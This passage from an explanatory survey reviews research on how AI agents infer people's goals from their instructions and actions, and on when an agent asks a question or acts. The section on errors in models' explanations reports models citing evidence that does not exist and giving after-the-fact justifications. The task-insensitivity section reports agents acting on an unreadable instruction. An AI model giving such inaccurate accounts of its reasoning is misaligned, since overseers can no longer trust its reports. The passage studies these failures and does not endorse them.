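Assuming a joint plan also keeps the calculation manageable. The agent only has to work out what plan a cooperative person would make for both of them and which parts they would say aloud, rather than what the person thinks the agent thinks the person wants, and so on. In the office example, a worker who only wanted to file the budget would plan for the agent to print one copy, so "twelve" fits a plan for a meeting much better.

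This speaker is cruder than the one in the rational speech act model. It mentions useful steps and keeps the sentence short, but it picks among them at random and doesn't check whether a listener might confuse one red key with another. CLIPS therefore relies on the person's movements to resolve some ambiguities that a more careful speaker would avoid.

### Three red keys

In one problem, the person walks some distance and says, "Can you pass me the red key?" The maze contains three red keys. A robot that follows the words literally has no basis for choosing among them and might bring Key 1 or Key 4. CLIPS infers that the person is heading for the yellow gem, so it picks up Key 2, the one that helps them reach it.

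Some invented numbers show how the two kinds of evidence work together. Suppose the walk fits the yellow and blue gems well, and the request for a red key fits the yellow and red gems well:

| Gem | P(movements) | P(words) | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.1200 | 86.0% |
| Red | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.0150 | 10.8% |
| Blue | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.0040 | 2.9% |
| Green | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.4% |

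The yellow and blue gems would tie at 44 percent if the agent considered only the movements, and the yellow and red gems would tie at 48 percent if it considered only the words. Only the yellow gem fits both, so its probability rises to 86 percent. Once the agent has a likely gem, it also has a likely key, because the joint plan for that gem includes a particular key.

The same calculation handles other vague instructions. If a person standing between two equally close doors asks the robot to unlock "this" door, the robot unlocks the one that leads toward a gem the person seems to want. In a simulated household, a person puts three plates on the table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The agent infers that it should bring three of each.

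In another maze problem, the person asks for a single red key but needs two to reach the gem. CLIPS infers that the plan requires two keys and picks up both. Taking the second key does no harm in a game where the keys belong to nobody. The office agent that prints fifteen copies when the worker asked for twelve is making the same kind of inference.

People also don't always divide work efficiently. Someone may ask the robot for a key that is closer to them than to the robot, which looks odd if a step costs both of them the same. CLIPS allows for this by using four possible sets of action costs, some of which are higher for the person's steps. With equal costs alone, it might count such a request as evidence that the person wants a different gem, when they just prefer to do less.

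### Why the agent's own inaction is not evidence

A joint plan predicts the robot's actions as well as the person's, so the robot can mislead itself by treating its own actions as evidence of the person's goal. Suppose the plan for one gem requires the robot to fetch a key immediately, so it would stand still on any given turn with a probability of 0.1. The plan for another gem gives the robot nothing to do, so it would stand still with a probability of 0.9. The robot has waited for three turns while the person walked. If it counts its own waiting as evidence, the gem that needs no help gains a factor of 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 over the other. The robot concludes that the person can manage alone, so it keeps waiting and becomes more certain with every turn.

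The robot's own moves are not evidence of which gem the person wants. The robot doesn't yet know the person's plan, so its moves come from its own decisions and not from that plan. An observer outside the maze could count both parties' moves as evidence if both were following the same plan. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that some earlier models of cooperation wrongly include the helper's own moves as evidence.

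They correct it with notation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed for reasoning about causes. Writing do(robot's actions) marks those actions as something the robot imposed on the situation. The agent keeps their effects, such as a door that is now open, but removes their probability from the product:

- Outside observer: multiply by P(person's action, robot's action | plan) at each step
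- Robot: multiply by P(person's action | plan) at each step

The agent should still learn from the person's reaction to the robot. If the person sees the robot standing idle and fetches the key themselves, that step is their own. The same rule applies to an office agent. If it has done nothing for an hour while a worker edits a report, its silence is not evidence that the worker wants to be left alone, though the worker's decision not to ask for help may be.

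### How well words and actions work together

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote 30 problems for the maze and 25 for the household, where the tasks include setting a table and collecting ingredients for a stew. They recruited 100 people in the United States to judge 15 maze problems each. The participants ticked every gem that seemed likely and every key or door that the robot should deal with.

The table gives the average results for the maze. Precision is the share of the keys and doors chosen by each method that were right, and recall is the share of the right keys and doors that the method chose.

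| Method | Probability of the true gem | Precision of help | Recall of help |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Words alone | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Actions alone | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Literal reading | none | 0.65 | 0.54 |

Guessing at random among four gems would give 0.25, so actions alone barely helped. Words alone did much better, and combining them with actions did better still. No method could have reached 1, because some problems leave two or three gems equally plausible. In the household, the probability of the true task was 0.63 for CLIPS, 0.37 for words alone and 0.25 for actions alone.

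The combination also produced judgments similar to people's. CLIPS's judgments of which gems were likely had a correlation of 0.93 with the average human answer, compared with 0.85 for a typical participant. Its lead over people in choosing help is less meaningful, because the researchers defined the right help as whatever an optimal plan consistent with the instruction would include, and CLIPS computes such plans.

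Help based on actions alone did badly partly because the agent stopped learning once the person had spoken. When it kept learning as the person continued to act, the precision of that help rose from 0.43 to 0.88. The agent seems to have learned early from the words what it could otherwise have learned by watching longer. That matters most when an agent has to act before the person does anything else, as office agents usually do.

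GPT-4V, OpenAI's model for text and images at the time, was given only a picture of the maze and no worked examples, whereas CLIPS received an exact description of every key, door and wall. In the red-key problem, GPT-4V reasoned that a person who wants a red key wants the red gem, and it chose Key 1. In other problems it referred to labels that weren't in the picture. Its score therefore mostly measures how well a model from late 2023 could read a diagram, and is very weak evidence about the models of 2026.

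### What the maze leaves out

The true goal was always on the agent's list of possible goals, which had four gems in the maze and six to twelve tasks in the household. CLIPS checks every combination of goal and instruction content, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that this stops working when there are many more combinations. Someone also had to decide in advance which steps people consider worth mentioning.

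The agent helped a program standing in for a person. The program followed a joint plan to its gem and switched to working alone only when the robot was clearly not cooperating. The researchers based the instructions on communication they had observed in exploratory studies, but they wrote the problems themselves. The results are good evidence that the calculation works when a speaker roughly fits the model, but they don't show how often real speakers fit it.

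A worker may, for example, wrongly believe that the agent can't open the calendar. They will then plan to send the guest list themselves, and their instruction won't mention it. An agent that assumes a joint plan based on its true abilities may infer something from the omission that the worker didn't intend. Pollack's point about false beliefs applies here to beliefs about the helper.

In one of the 30 maze problems, CLIPS gave the true gem a low probability. The person took an inefficient route to the gem they wanted, so the agent inferred a different gem and confidently carried out the wrong steps. It had no way to ask which gem the person wanted. The researchers suggest that later versions should plan questions as well as actions, but that would have helped here only if the agent had noticed that it might be wrong.

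### Predicting the subgoal before the task

A maze with four gems leaves open whether the approach would work in a crowded house. Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum (2023), in *HandMeThat*, built a benchmark for that setting. Each episode describes a household in text, typically with more than 200 movable objects. A simulated person works toward a hidden goal, stops partway, and asks the robot for something. A rational speech act speaker generates the request. In the second version of the benchmark, which has 116,146 episodes, the robot always has to bring an object. The episodes have four levels of difficulty:

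- Level 1: The words alone identify the right object.
- Level 2: Several objects fit the words, but the person's earlier actions show which of them serve the goal.
- Level 3: The robot also has to consider why the person chose these words, as with the book on the sofa.
- Level 4: The request remains ambiguous even then. Any fruit would complete the picnic, for instance, but the person wants an apple.

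At Level 4, the robot can rely only on what people tend to want or on what this person tends to want. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) infers a user's preferences from a few demonstrations and applies them to underspecified instructions in new scenes.

Wan, Wu and colleagues' system for this benchmark is FISER (Follow Instructions with Social and Embodied Reasoning). It learns to make a series of predictions, whereas CLIPS compares whole plans by cost. Suppose a person has been putting books into a box and says, "Could you pass that from the sofa?" FISER can first predict the *subgoal* that the person wants help with, such as having all the books in the box. It then predicts the robot's task, handing over a particular book, and finally chooses the robot's actions. A simpler version skips the subgoal and begins with the task.

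The researchers trained small models of about five million parameters to do this. They also prompted GPT-4 Turbo, a much larger general-purpose model, to reason in the same order. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each succeeded:

| Level | People | GPT-4 Turbo, direct | GPT-4 Turbo, task first | Small model, direct | Small model, task first | Small model, subgoal then task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
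| 1 | 100 | 82 | 80 | 78 | 89 | 72 |
| 2 | 80 | 25 | 36 | 55 | 74 | 74 |
| 3 | 40 | 13 | 18 | 36 | 52 | 52 |
| 4 | 30 | 9 | 17 | 38 | 43 | 51 |

Predicting the robot's task before acting helped the small model at every level and GPT-4 Turbo at every level where the words were ambiguous. This supports the general idea of working out what the person means before deciding what to do.

Predicting the subgoal raised the small model's success from 43 to 51 percent at Level 4, where knowing what people usually want is most useful. It made no difference at Levels 2 and 3, and lowered success from 89 to 72 percent at Level 1. Wan and colleagues explain the drop by saying that the model doesn't need the larger goal to follow clear instructions, so predicting it uses up capacity needed for planning.

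A simpler reason may be that FISER replaces the record of the person's actions with a single predicted subgoal. At Level 1 that prediction was right only 74 percent of the time, and adding this step lowered the share of correctly identified objects from 93 to 82 percent. CLIPS instead keeps a probability for every candidate goal, so the words of an instruction can still make the right goal more likely than a wrong early favorite. FISER's step helps with the vaguest requests but causes errors on some clear ones, so it may do more harm than good for an agent that mostly follows clear instructions.

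### When the simulated speaker leaves out too much

The small model did better than people at Levels 3 and 4, but this does not show that it understands people better than people do. It learned from episodes from the same generator as the test, so it could pick up the simulated person's habits, whereas the human participants got only an introduction to the setting.

GPT-4 Turbo's errors suggest the same conclusion. It sometimes brought objects that were already where they belonged, and it failed at planning the steps in about a fifth of the Level 2 episodes that the researchers examined. But it also handed a radish to a person who was making soup, because some soups contain radish. The benchmark counted this as a wrong intention because radish soup wasn't among its goals, though the guess would be reasonable in many kitchens.

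Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated speaker is flawed because it chooses words for a listener who already knows the person's goal, and leaves out whatever such a listener wouldn't need. The robot doesn't know the goal, so some Level 3 requests contain too little information for anyone to follow. The researchers took this shortcut because calculating what a listener could infer about so many possible goals would have been too slow. People make a similar mistake when they overestimate how obvious their purpose is, and an agent that assumes they have said enough will then be overconfident.

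### Later systems in the same settings

*Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) uses the maze again to test a system called Tomcat. Tomcat gives a language model the grid as text, along with the person's movements and words, and prompts it for an interpretation and a plan. No planner checks the answer, and Tomcat doesn't compute probabilities for the different gems. The test has 20 problems on 16 of the CLIPS layouts, with eight clear instructions, six incomplete ones and six ambiguous ones.

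GPT-4o identified the person's goal in 85 percent of the problems and DeepSeek-R1 in 80 percent when the prompt included seven worked examples that spelled out the reasoning. The 52 students, who each worked on ten problems, averaged 80 percent. Saad and colleagues conclude that the two models performed about as well as people. However, the students had seen only two example problems. When the prompt gave the models roughly the same information as the students, GPT-4o scored 50 percent and DeepSeek-R1 60 percent. A smaller model, Gemma-3-27B, scored 5 percent with this prompt and 30 percent with the worked examples. There were only 20 problems, so one answer changes a model's score by five percentage points, and small differences between scores mean little.

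In the problem people found hardest, the right answer depends on the person's movement. The person walks toward a blue key and says, "Can you go get the red key?" One red key is within reach and another is behind a blue door. The person is getting the blue key for a later door on the way to the gem, so the robot should fetch the red key it can reach. Only 56 percent of the students identified the goal, and some chose the red key behind the blue door. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 both answered correctly when given the worked examples.

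The models also had to say whether each instruction was clear. GPT-4o recognized all 12 unclear ones, but its published scores imply that it also labeled five of the eight clear ones unclear. Without the worked examples, it labeled all 20 unclear, so an agent that asked a question whenever it used that label would have asked about every instruction.

In *CEMIR vs. FISER*, Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues (2026) returned to HandMeThat and tested FISER's prompting method on 400 episodes with several models. The strongest, GPT-5, released in 2025, succeeded in 81 percent of the episodes at Level 1, but only 18 percent at Level 2, 8 percent at Level 3 and 7 percent at Level 4. It could evidently carry out a clear request, and most of the difficulty lay in working out what the person wanted.

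At the three ambiguous levels, GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4 Turbo had done in 2024. This doesn't show that the newer model is worse at understanding people, because the tests differed. Hosseynzadeh and colleagues used a different sample of episodes and gave the models two solved examples drawn at random. The 2024 prompts included information about the kinds of goal in the benchmark, and knowing which goals are possible gives an agent a large advantage.

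The same study tested whether describing the situation more vividly helps. For each of the person's actions, one program wrote a short scene description and another turned it into a picture, and the model received both along with the original text. Overall success with GPT-5 was 29.1 percent with these additions and 28.7 percent with FISER's prompts. None of the 16 comparisons across models and levels showed a reliable difference. One would expect this from Bayes' rule, because the descriptions and pictures came from text the model already had and so contained no new evidence about the goal.

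New evidence has to come from the person, and a cooperative person can supply it with actions as well as words. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) study *assistance games*, in which a person knows the goal and a robot has to infer it to help. They identify a class of these games in which the robot can work out the goal after a single step, if the person acts to make the goal clear and the robot interprets the action with that in mind.

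Suppose a person is building a tower with either a red or a blue block on top. Both towers need one red and one blue block at the bottom, which the person can place in either order. A recognizer based only on effort can't infer the goal from the order, because both orders are equally efficient for both towers. But a person who wants a red top can place the red block first as a hint, and a robot that interprets the order as a hint will fetch another red block.

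The gain depends on the robot being right that the person chose with it in mind. If the person took the nearest block without thinking about the robot, the robot will find a message in a choice that had none. Likewise, an agent that assumes an instruction was carefully worded can learn a great deal from "the one on the sofa", but it will learn something false if the person was looking at the coat and said the first thing that came to mind.

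## Using language models to recognize goals

CLIPS makes only limited use of its language model. A simpler design gives the language model the situation, the person's actions and the instruction, and asks it what the person wants. An office or coding agent built on a language model does this implicitly whenever it reads an instruction.

Using language models to recognize goals is appealing because they are trained on a great deal of text about what people want, so nobody has to list the goals or the effects of every action. A recognizer limited to three reasons for printing the budget cannot account for a poster-size page, but a language model can easily suggest that the worker wants to hang it on a wall.

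The drawback of a language model is that its confidence is hard to check, because when it writes "83 percent" there is no explicit calculation to inspect. If an explicit recognizer gives a meeting that probability, the designer can trace the number to a prior, some plan costs and a value of β, and look for the one that is wrong.

These numbers also tend to be too high. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), agents' stated confidence consistently exceeded their success rate, although it was still useful for ranking. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found that models were up to 26 percent more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. An agent that judges whether it has understood the worker is therefore likely to be overconfident.

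A language model can also do only part of the inference. *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (2026) describes a system that tries to infer a negotiator's priorities. A language model scores how well the conversation fits each of six possible orderings of those priorities, and a separate module turns the scores into a posterior. The designer can inspect the posterior, but the language model's scores are not guaranteed to behave like true likelihoods.

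### Scoring candidate goals from observed actions

Language models have become good at making plans. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) reports valid plans of several hundred steps. Goal recognition might seem easier than planning, since the model only has to compare candidate goals with what somebody did.

In May 2026, *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* put this to the test with four models that received no training or worked examples for the task. The problems came from four standard planning domains:

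- Blocks World: building a tower of lettered blocks, with about 20 candidate goals
- Campus: a student's activity, with two candidates
- Driverlog: deliveries by truck, with about seven candidates
- Dock-Worker Robots: moving containers, with about seven candidates and plans of about 50 actions

Each model received the rules of the domain, the starting state, the candidate goals, and 10 to 100 percent of the actions in a plan. It had to give every candidate a score, with the scores adding up to 1, then list the goals tied for the highest score and explain its reasoning. An answer counted as accurate if the true goal was among those tied at the top. The baseline, landmark counting, scores a goal by how many of its necessary steps the person has completed.

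The table gives averages over all problems, first with 10 percent of the actions visible and then with all of them:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Goals returned | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark counting | 45 → 99 | 1.3 → 1.2 | 39 → 89 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67 → 97 | 4.9 → 1.3 | 28 → 94 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47 → 79 | 4.6 → 1.3 | 15 → 66 |
| GPT-4o | 44 → 45 | 4.1 → 1.8 | 16 → 32 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3 → 25 | 0.1 → 0.3 | 3 → 24 |

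Accuracy alone is misleading because a recognizer can raise it by returning more goals. One that always returned every candidate would be 100 percent accurate but useless. Precision, which here means the chance of being right when picking one of the recognizer's tied goals at random, corrects for this. Returning every candidate would give a precision of about 10 percent on these problems.

By this measure, GPT-OSS-20B loses its lead over landmark counting when few actions are visible. It was more accurate (67 percent against 45) because it returned almost four times as many goals, but it would have picked the right goal less often (28 percent against 39). GPT-5.4 was only slightly better than returning every possible goal.

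GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to 37 percent when the visible share of actions rose from 10 to 30 percent. The extra evidence still helped, since the model cut its list from 4.6 goals to 2.0 and its precision rose from 15 to 22 percent.

The same reasoning changes the interpretation of two GPT-4o results. GPT-4o did use some of the additional evidence, although the paper says it failed to because its accuracy stayed near 45 percent. When given every action, it returned fewer than half as many goals, and its precision doubled. Its perfect accuracy on Campus is also weak evidence for the paper's view that general knowledge is enough when there are only two familiar goals. With a tenth of the actions visible, GPT-4o returned an average of 1.9 of the two goals, and its precision was 53 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

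Long plans were especially difficult for GPT-5.4. With every action visible, its list included the right goal in 96 percent of the Driverlog problems but only 54 percent of the Dock-Worker Robots problems. GPT-OSS-20B and landmark counting both reached 93 percent on the Dock-Worker Robots problems.

GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, did much better than GPT-5.4, but it also wrote far more. It produced 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per problem, including its reasoning, while GPT-5.4 produced about 1,200. GPT-5.4's tokens had to cover a score for each candidate and an explanation, which left little room for working through the actions first. The comparison therefore partly reflects how long each model worked on its answer, and GPT-5.4 might do much better with more time. Each model also attempted each problem only once. The results for Qwen 3.5-9B are even less informative, because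 it often returned nothing.

### Errors in the models' explanations

The explanations contain mistakes that the scores alone would not reveal. Some cite evidence that doesn't exist. In one problem, GPT-4o was shown someone putting down block D, wrote that no candidate specifically involved placing D there, and scored all the candidates equally, although several mentioned D. In another, it gave the maximum score to a tower with M on top of O, but the actions it was shown involved neither block.

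Others are too confident given the evidence. After seeing 30 percent of the actions in one problem, GPT-5.4 narrowed the list to a few goals that included the right one. It then chose a wrong goal that required block P to be clear, because the latest action had cleared it. People often clear a block on the way to something else, so the model should have raised that goal's score only slightly and kept the other goals as candidates.

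The order of the candidates seemed to matter too. GPT-4o tended to favor the first one listed, and all the models gave less weight to those in the middle. Order has no effect in Bayes' rule, so a designer can check for this error by shuffling the candidates and prompting the model again. The researchers noticed the pattern while reading the models' answers but did not run this test, so the size of the effect is unknown.

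Some of the other errors are partly due to the prompt, which omitted the fact that actions might be missing. Missing actions can make a sequence look impossible. For example, a person seems to lift block A and then pick up P with the same hand, because the sequence leaves out the step in which they put A down. GPT-5.4 found the right goal despite such a gap, while GPT-OSS-20B responded to an apparently impossible sequence by giving all 21 candidates the same score.

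The models also wrote their explanations after the scores, so an explanation may be a made-up justification. An office agent's explanation of why it printed fifteen copies has the same weakness. A false statement in the explanation is a good reason to distrust the agent's guess, but a sensible explanation doesn't prove that the agent reached its guess that way.

### Learning from repeated choices

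A recognizer should become more accurate as it sees more of what a person does. *Neuro-Symbolic Hierarchical Intention Anticipation in Human Behavior* (2026) describes a system built for household activity that identified the person's overall activity 67 percent of the time after a quarter of an episode and 81 percent after three quarters.

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested whether general-purpose language models improve in the same way. In each of five rounds, a simulated traveler chooses one of three flights based on fixed, unstated preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. The assistant predicts each choice and then learns what the traveler picked. There are only 624 possible travelers, so a program can apply Bayes' rule exactly.

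The exact program predicted new choices correctly 58 percent of the time after one round and 81 percent after five, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Over the same rounds, Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 45 to 51 percent, GPT-4.1 Mini went from 40 to 42, and the small model Gemma 2 9B stayed at 37. People went from 39 to 47 percent, so the task is hard for them too. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* gives the example of a model that starts with the reasonable assumption that everyone wants the cheapest option, but doesn't revise it when a traveler keeps paying more for a direct flight.

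Qiu and colleagues then trained Gemma 2 9B on the travelers' actual choices, which raised its final accuracy to 61 percent. Training it instead on the exact program's predictions raised its final accuracy to 76 percent, even though many of those predictions were wrong. In an early round, the traveler's actual choice may depend on a preference that no assistant could know about yet, whereas the program's prediction is always a reasonable response to the evidence so far.

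In October 2026, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues examined the internal representations of these trained models in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. They could read estimates of the traveler's preferences from the middle layers of the model trained on the program's predictions, and changing those estimates partly changed the model's recommendations. So the model had learned more than a set of typical answers. But it put more probability on the flight it ranked highest than the exact program did, which matters if an agent uses that probability to decide whether to act.

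Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, trained models to match their confidence to how often they answer correctly with the evidence available. On medical diagnosis and questions that require several facts, this lowered the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes, by up to 60 percent. Researchers could try the same with instructions, but they would first have to collect instructions whose real purpose is known.

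### Finding goals the person left out

The flight and planning tests give the model a complete set of possibilities, but *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, November 2026) does not. In this study, a simulated human has several goals, and the robot has been given only some of them. For instance, the human wants block 5 on block 1, block 3 on block 4, and block 2 in the robot's hand, but the robot knows only about the first goal.

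The language model is given the robot's goals and the plan that the human expects the robot to follow. The human has false beliefs about the starting state, so the plan wouldn't work. As in Pollack's example of the call to the hospital, a plan based on a mistake can still reveal what the person wants. The model has to identify which results of the plan the human wanted and which are side effects. The plan is as short as possible given the human's beliefs, so a step that serves none of the known goals suggests a hidden one.

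The researchers created 500 such problems in five domains. Depending on the domain, Qwen3.5-27B found 44 to 75 percent of the hidden goals and Gemma-4-26B 30 to 49 percent. Both models named the exact set of goals much less often.

None of the models asked the human a question on its own initiative. This is weak evidence about how they would behave in a conversation, because the prompt called for the possible goals and a final answer, and didn't mention that the model could ask questions.

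Sikes and Sreedharan then told the models to write questions, had another language model answer them, and repeated the test. The table shows how often each model named the complete set of goals before and after it received the answers, with otherwise identical prompts:

| Domain | Gemma-4-26B (%) | Qwen3.5-27B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13 → 42 | 19 → 27 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 20 → 18 | 24 → 13 |
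| Driverlog | 31 → 32 | 39 → 31 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 22 → 21 | 52 → 37 |
| Satellite (taking images) | 4 → 8 | 12 → 11 |

The answers helped Gemma greatly in one domain and made Qwen worse in most domains. One reason is that both models more often gave goals that the human didn't have. The share of answers with at least one such goal rose from 17 to 33 percent for Gemma and from 11 to 36 percent for Qwen. An agent that acts on such a goal does something nobody wanted, which may be worse than missing a real goal.

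The quality of the answers also varied. The model playing the human had access to the true goals and sometimes listed them, so the other model had nothing to infer. At other times it gave false information, such as saying that the robot's list of goals was complete when it wasn't. The experiment therefore can't separate the value of asking questions from the reliability of the answers. It also tested only fairly small open models and included no explicit recognizer for comparison.

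### When the goal changes during a conversation

People often change their goals while working with an assistant, but goal recognizers usually assume that the goal stays the same. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, distinguish three kinds of change. A user looking for a restaurant in New York may add that they are vegan, correct the location to Brooklyn, or stop searching and ask the assistant to book a table.

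To measure the effect, the researchers took existing problems with known answers and built conversations backward from them. Earlier messages reveal some details, give wrong details that the user later corrects, or ask for a related task. The last message completes the original problem, so the original answer key still applies to the final answer.

They tested nine models in July 2026, including several versions of GPT, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6. The table shows the percentage of problems that GPT-5.5 solved. Each kind of change occurs twice in a conversation, so the last row has six changes over seven messages:

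| Conversation | Math | Database queries | Web research | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one message | 99 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Details added | 96 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Details corrected | 97 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Task switched | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| All three | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

Tack and colleagues describe the task switch as consistently the hardest change. That is true for math and database queries, but on web research GPT-5.5 lost far more when details arrived late than when the task switched. This is probably because a search based on half the details leads to the wrong pages, which then stay in the conversation. The coding test has only 50 problems, so each one counts for two percentage points.

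Longer conversations alone did not cause the decline. GPT-5.1 solved 87 percent of the math problems after four messages with one change of each kind. Adding three repeated messages barely changed the result, at 87.5 percent, but adding three more changes lowered it to 82 percent.

The failures come from two sources, the first of which is losing track of the goal. When asked to state what the user currently wanted, GPT-5.1 was right at least 96 percent of the time after the user added or corrected details, but only 89 percent after the user switched tasks once and 82 percent after two switches.

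The second is failing to act on a known goal. In the database conversations with task switches, the researchers added a correct summary of the user's current request to each message after the first. GPT-5.5's score rose from 65 to 75 percent, still short of the 80 percent it reached when given everything at once. So a perfect goal recognizer would have recovered about two thirds of the loss, and the rest presumably comes from old material distracting the model.

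Reasoning did not help GPT-5.1 much, as it solved 82 percent of the math problems with reasoning and 83 percent without. Training was more effective. A small model, Qwen3-4B, improved from 64 to 76 percent after training on such conversations.

Three of the nine models solved none of the coding problems when the request changed. At least for GPT-5.1, this was mainly because it used up its limit of 100 tool calls per message, mostly on searching through files, rather than because it failed to follow the user.

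These conversations could be harder than ordinary ones because few people change their request six times in seven messages. They could also be easier in one respect, since the simulated user usually announces a change with a phrase such as "Wait, I need to correct that," while a real worker may just start talking about something else. The scores show that models lose accuracy when a request changes, but they don't measure how often this happens to people at work.

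### Newer models and everyday requests

The three studies did not test the newest models or any of Anthropic's Claude models. Other tests, some closer to everyday use, give mixed results. In *MyPCBench* (2026), agents work on a computer full of one person's records and have to infer unstated habits, such as how much the person usually tips. Claude Opus got 82 percent of these tasks completely right and GPT-5.5 got 45 percent, though there were only 11 tasks. An office agent would find this kind of keyhole evidence in a calendar, and writing a planning model for it would be laborious.

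Listing the possible goals remains harder than choosing among them. *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (2025), a study from Meta, uses recordings from devices such as smart glasses to predict what help the wearer wants. The best model chose the right goal from a list 84 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for people. When models had to come up with the goal themselves, they produced a relevant one only 55 percent of the time. Ordinary instructions don't come with a list of goals, so the 55 percent figure is probably the better guide.

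Models can also rely too much on the situation and too little on the instruction's wording. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, interrupted agents mid-task and replaced the instruction with "xxxx". Although the prompt explicitly allowed a clarifying question, GPT-5.6-Sol took an action in 81 percent of its responses in a simulated household and 95 percent in an online shop.

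The agent could still see what it had supposedly done so far, which is some evidence of the goal. But an agent standing next to a shelf with a book in its hand may have been told to put the book on the desk rather than on the shelf. In household situations, GPT-5.6-Sol acted 99.7 percent of the time when the earlier steps suggested an obvious next one, compared with 29 percent when those steps left a choice open. It evidently responded to whether a next step was apparent, even though it had no readable instruction showing whether that step was wanted.

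Stating the goal correctly doesn't solve this problem either. Liu and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to repeat the task before each action. In one case, the model wrote that two cellphones belonged in the safe but then put the one it was holding in a drawer.

*NFTBench*, a November 2026 test of 15 models, suggests that carrying out requests and noticing unclear ones are separate abilities. Its tasks involve NFTs, digital certificates of ownership that people trade online, and some don't make clear what the user wants. Twelve of the models solved more than 70 percent of the artificial tasks that they could carry out without asking a question, but ten solved at most 30 percent of those that required a clarifying question. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash each succeeded on 194 of the 213 tasks, but on the 13 tasks that required a question, Opus succeeded on 11 and DeepSeek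 on 6.

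## Choosing whether to act, look or ask when several plans fit

Even when an agent has a good estimate of what a person wants, two or more plans often remain plausible. Suppose the office agent thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the worker wants copies of the budget for all fifteen people on the calendar, and a 40 percent chance that the worker wants them only for the twelve staff members. It could follow the more likely plan and print fifteen. It could print twelve, which both plans require, and leave the other three for later. It could also check how many copies the worker printed for the last meeting, ask the worker, or wait in case the worker's next message makes the plan clear.

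### Choosing the step with the lowest expected cost

CLIPS, the maze system that infers a joint plan for the person and the robot, chooses its actions by expected cost. For each action, it estimates how much effort reaching each gem would then take, and averages these costs using the posterior:

expected cost of an action = sum over goals of P(goal) × cost of reaching that goal after the action

In one problem from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the person asks the robot to unlock a red door, and there are two. Door 3 leads to both the blue and the green gem, and Door 2 does not. Suppose the remaining costs are as follows:

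| Action | Blue gem (55%) | Green gem (45%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock Door 2 | 6 | 20 | 12.3 |
| Unlock Door 3 | 8 | 9 | 8.45 |

A robot that committed to the most likely gem, the blue one, would unlock Door 2. The expected-cost rule picks Door 3, which is slightly worse if the person wants the blue gem but much better if they want the green one. CLIPS and most of the human judges also preferred Door 3.

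In another problem, the person could be heading for any of three gems on the left side of the maze. One yellow key helps with all three, so the robot can fetch it without working out which gem the person wants.

### Why this rule never values a question

The cost of reaching a gem after an action is calculated as if the robot will then follow a good plan for that gem, which it can do only if it knows which gem the person wants. The rule therefore accounts for the uncertainty for one step and then treats it as gone. Researchers call this shortcut the Q_MDP approximation.

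Suppose the robot faces two doors, both equally likely to be the right one, and unlocking the wrong one wastes ten steps. Unlocking either door wastes five steps on average. Waiting wastes only one, because the rule assumes that the robot will know the right door on its next turn. Asking also takes a turn, and it interrupts the person. By this calculation, asking has no advantage over waiting, so a robot following the rule never asks.

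The same assumption can make waiting look better than it is. If the person stands still until the robot acts, the robot gets no new evidence on the next turn and waits again.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest replacing the shortcut with *belief-space planning*, in which the agent also plans for what it will know later. The agent could then compare what it would do after each possible answer with what it would do without an answer. This takes much more computation, but a simpler rule is enough for many instructions.

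### When a question is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that the agent's preferred plan is right. Acting on a wrong plan costs L, and a question costs c in the same units. If the answer settles the matter, asking costs c and acting costs (1 − p) × L on average. The agent should therefore ask when:

(1 − p) × L > c

Equivalently, the agent should ask when p is below 1 − c/L. If L is 10 and c is 1, the threshold is 0.9. At p = 0.8, the expected loss from acting is 2, which is more than c, so the agent should ask. At p = 0.95, the expected loss is 0.5, which is less than c, so it should act.

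Emptying the drafts folder could destroy the only scan of a signed contract, so L might be 1,000 there. The agent should then act only if p is above 0.999. At 0.95, acting would cost 50 on average, which is far more than the worker's irritation at one question. (Some actions need permission however likely the goal is, and a high p doesn't provide it.)

The rule works only if p is accurate. Suppose L is 10 and an agent states a confidence of 0.95, but is right only 70 percent of the time in such cases. It calculates an expected loss of 0.5 from acting, but the actual average is 3, so it should have asked. When L is 1,000, the agent has to distinguish a probability of 0.99 from one of 0.999, and checking whether it can would take thousands of past instructions.

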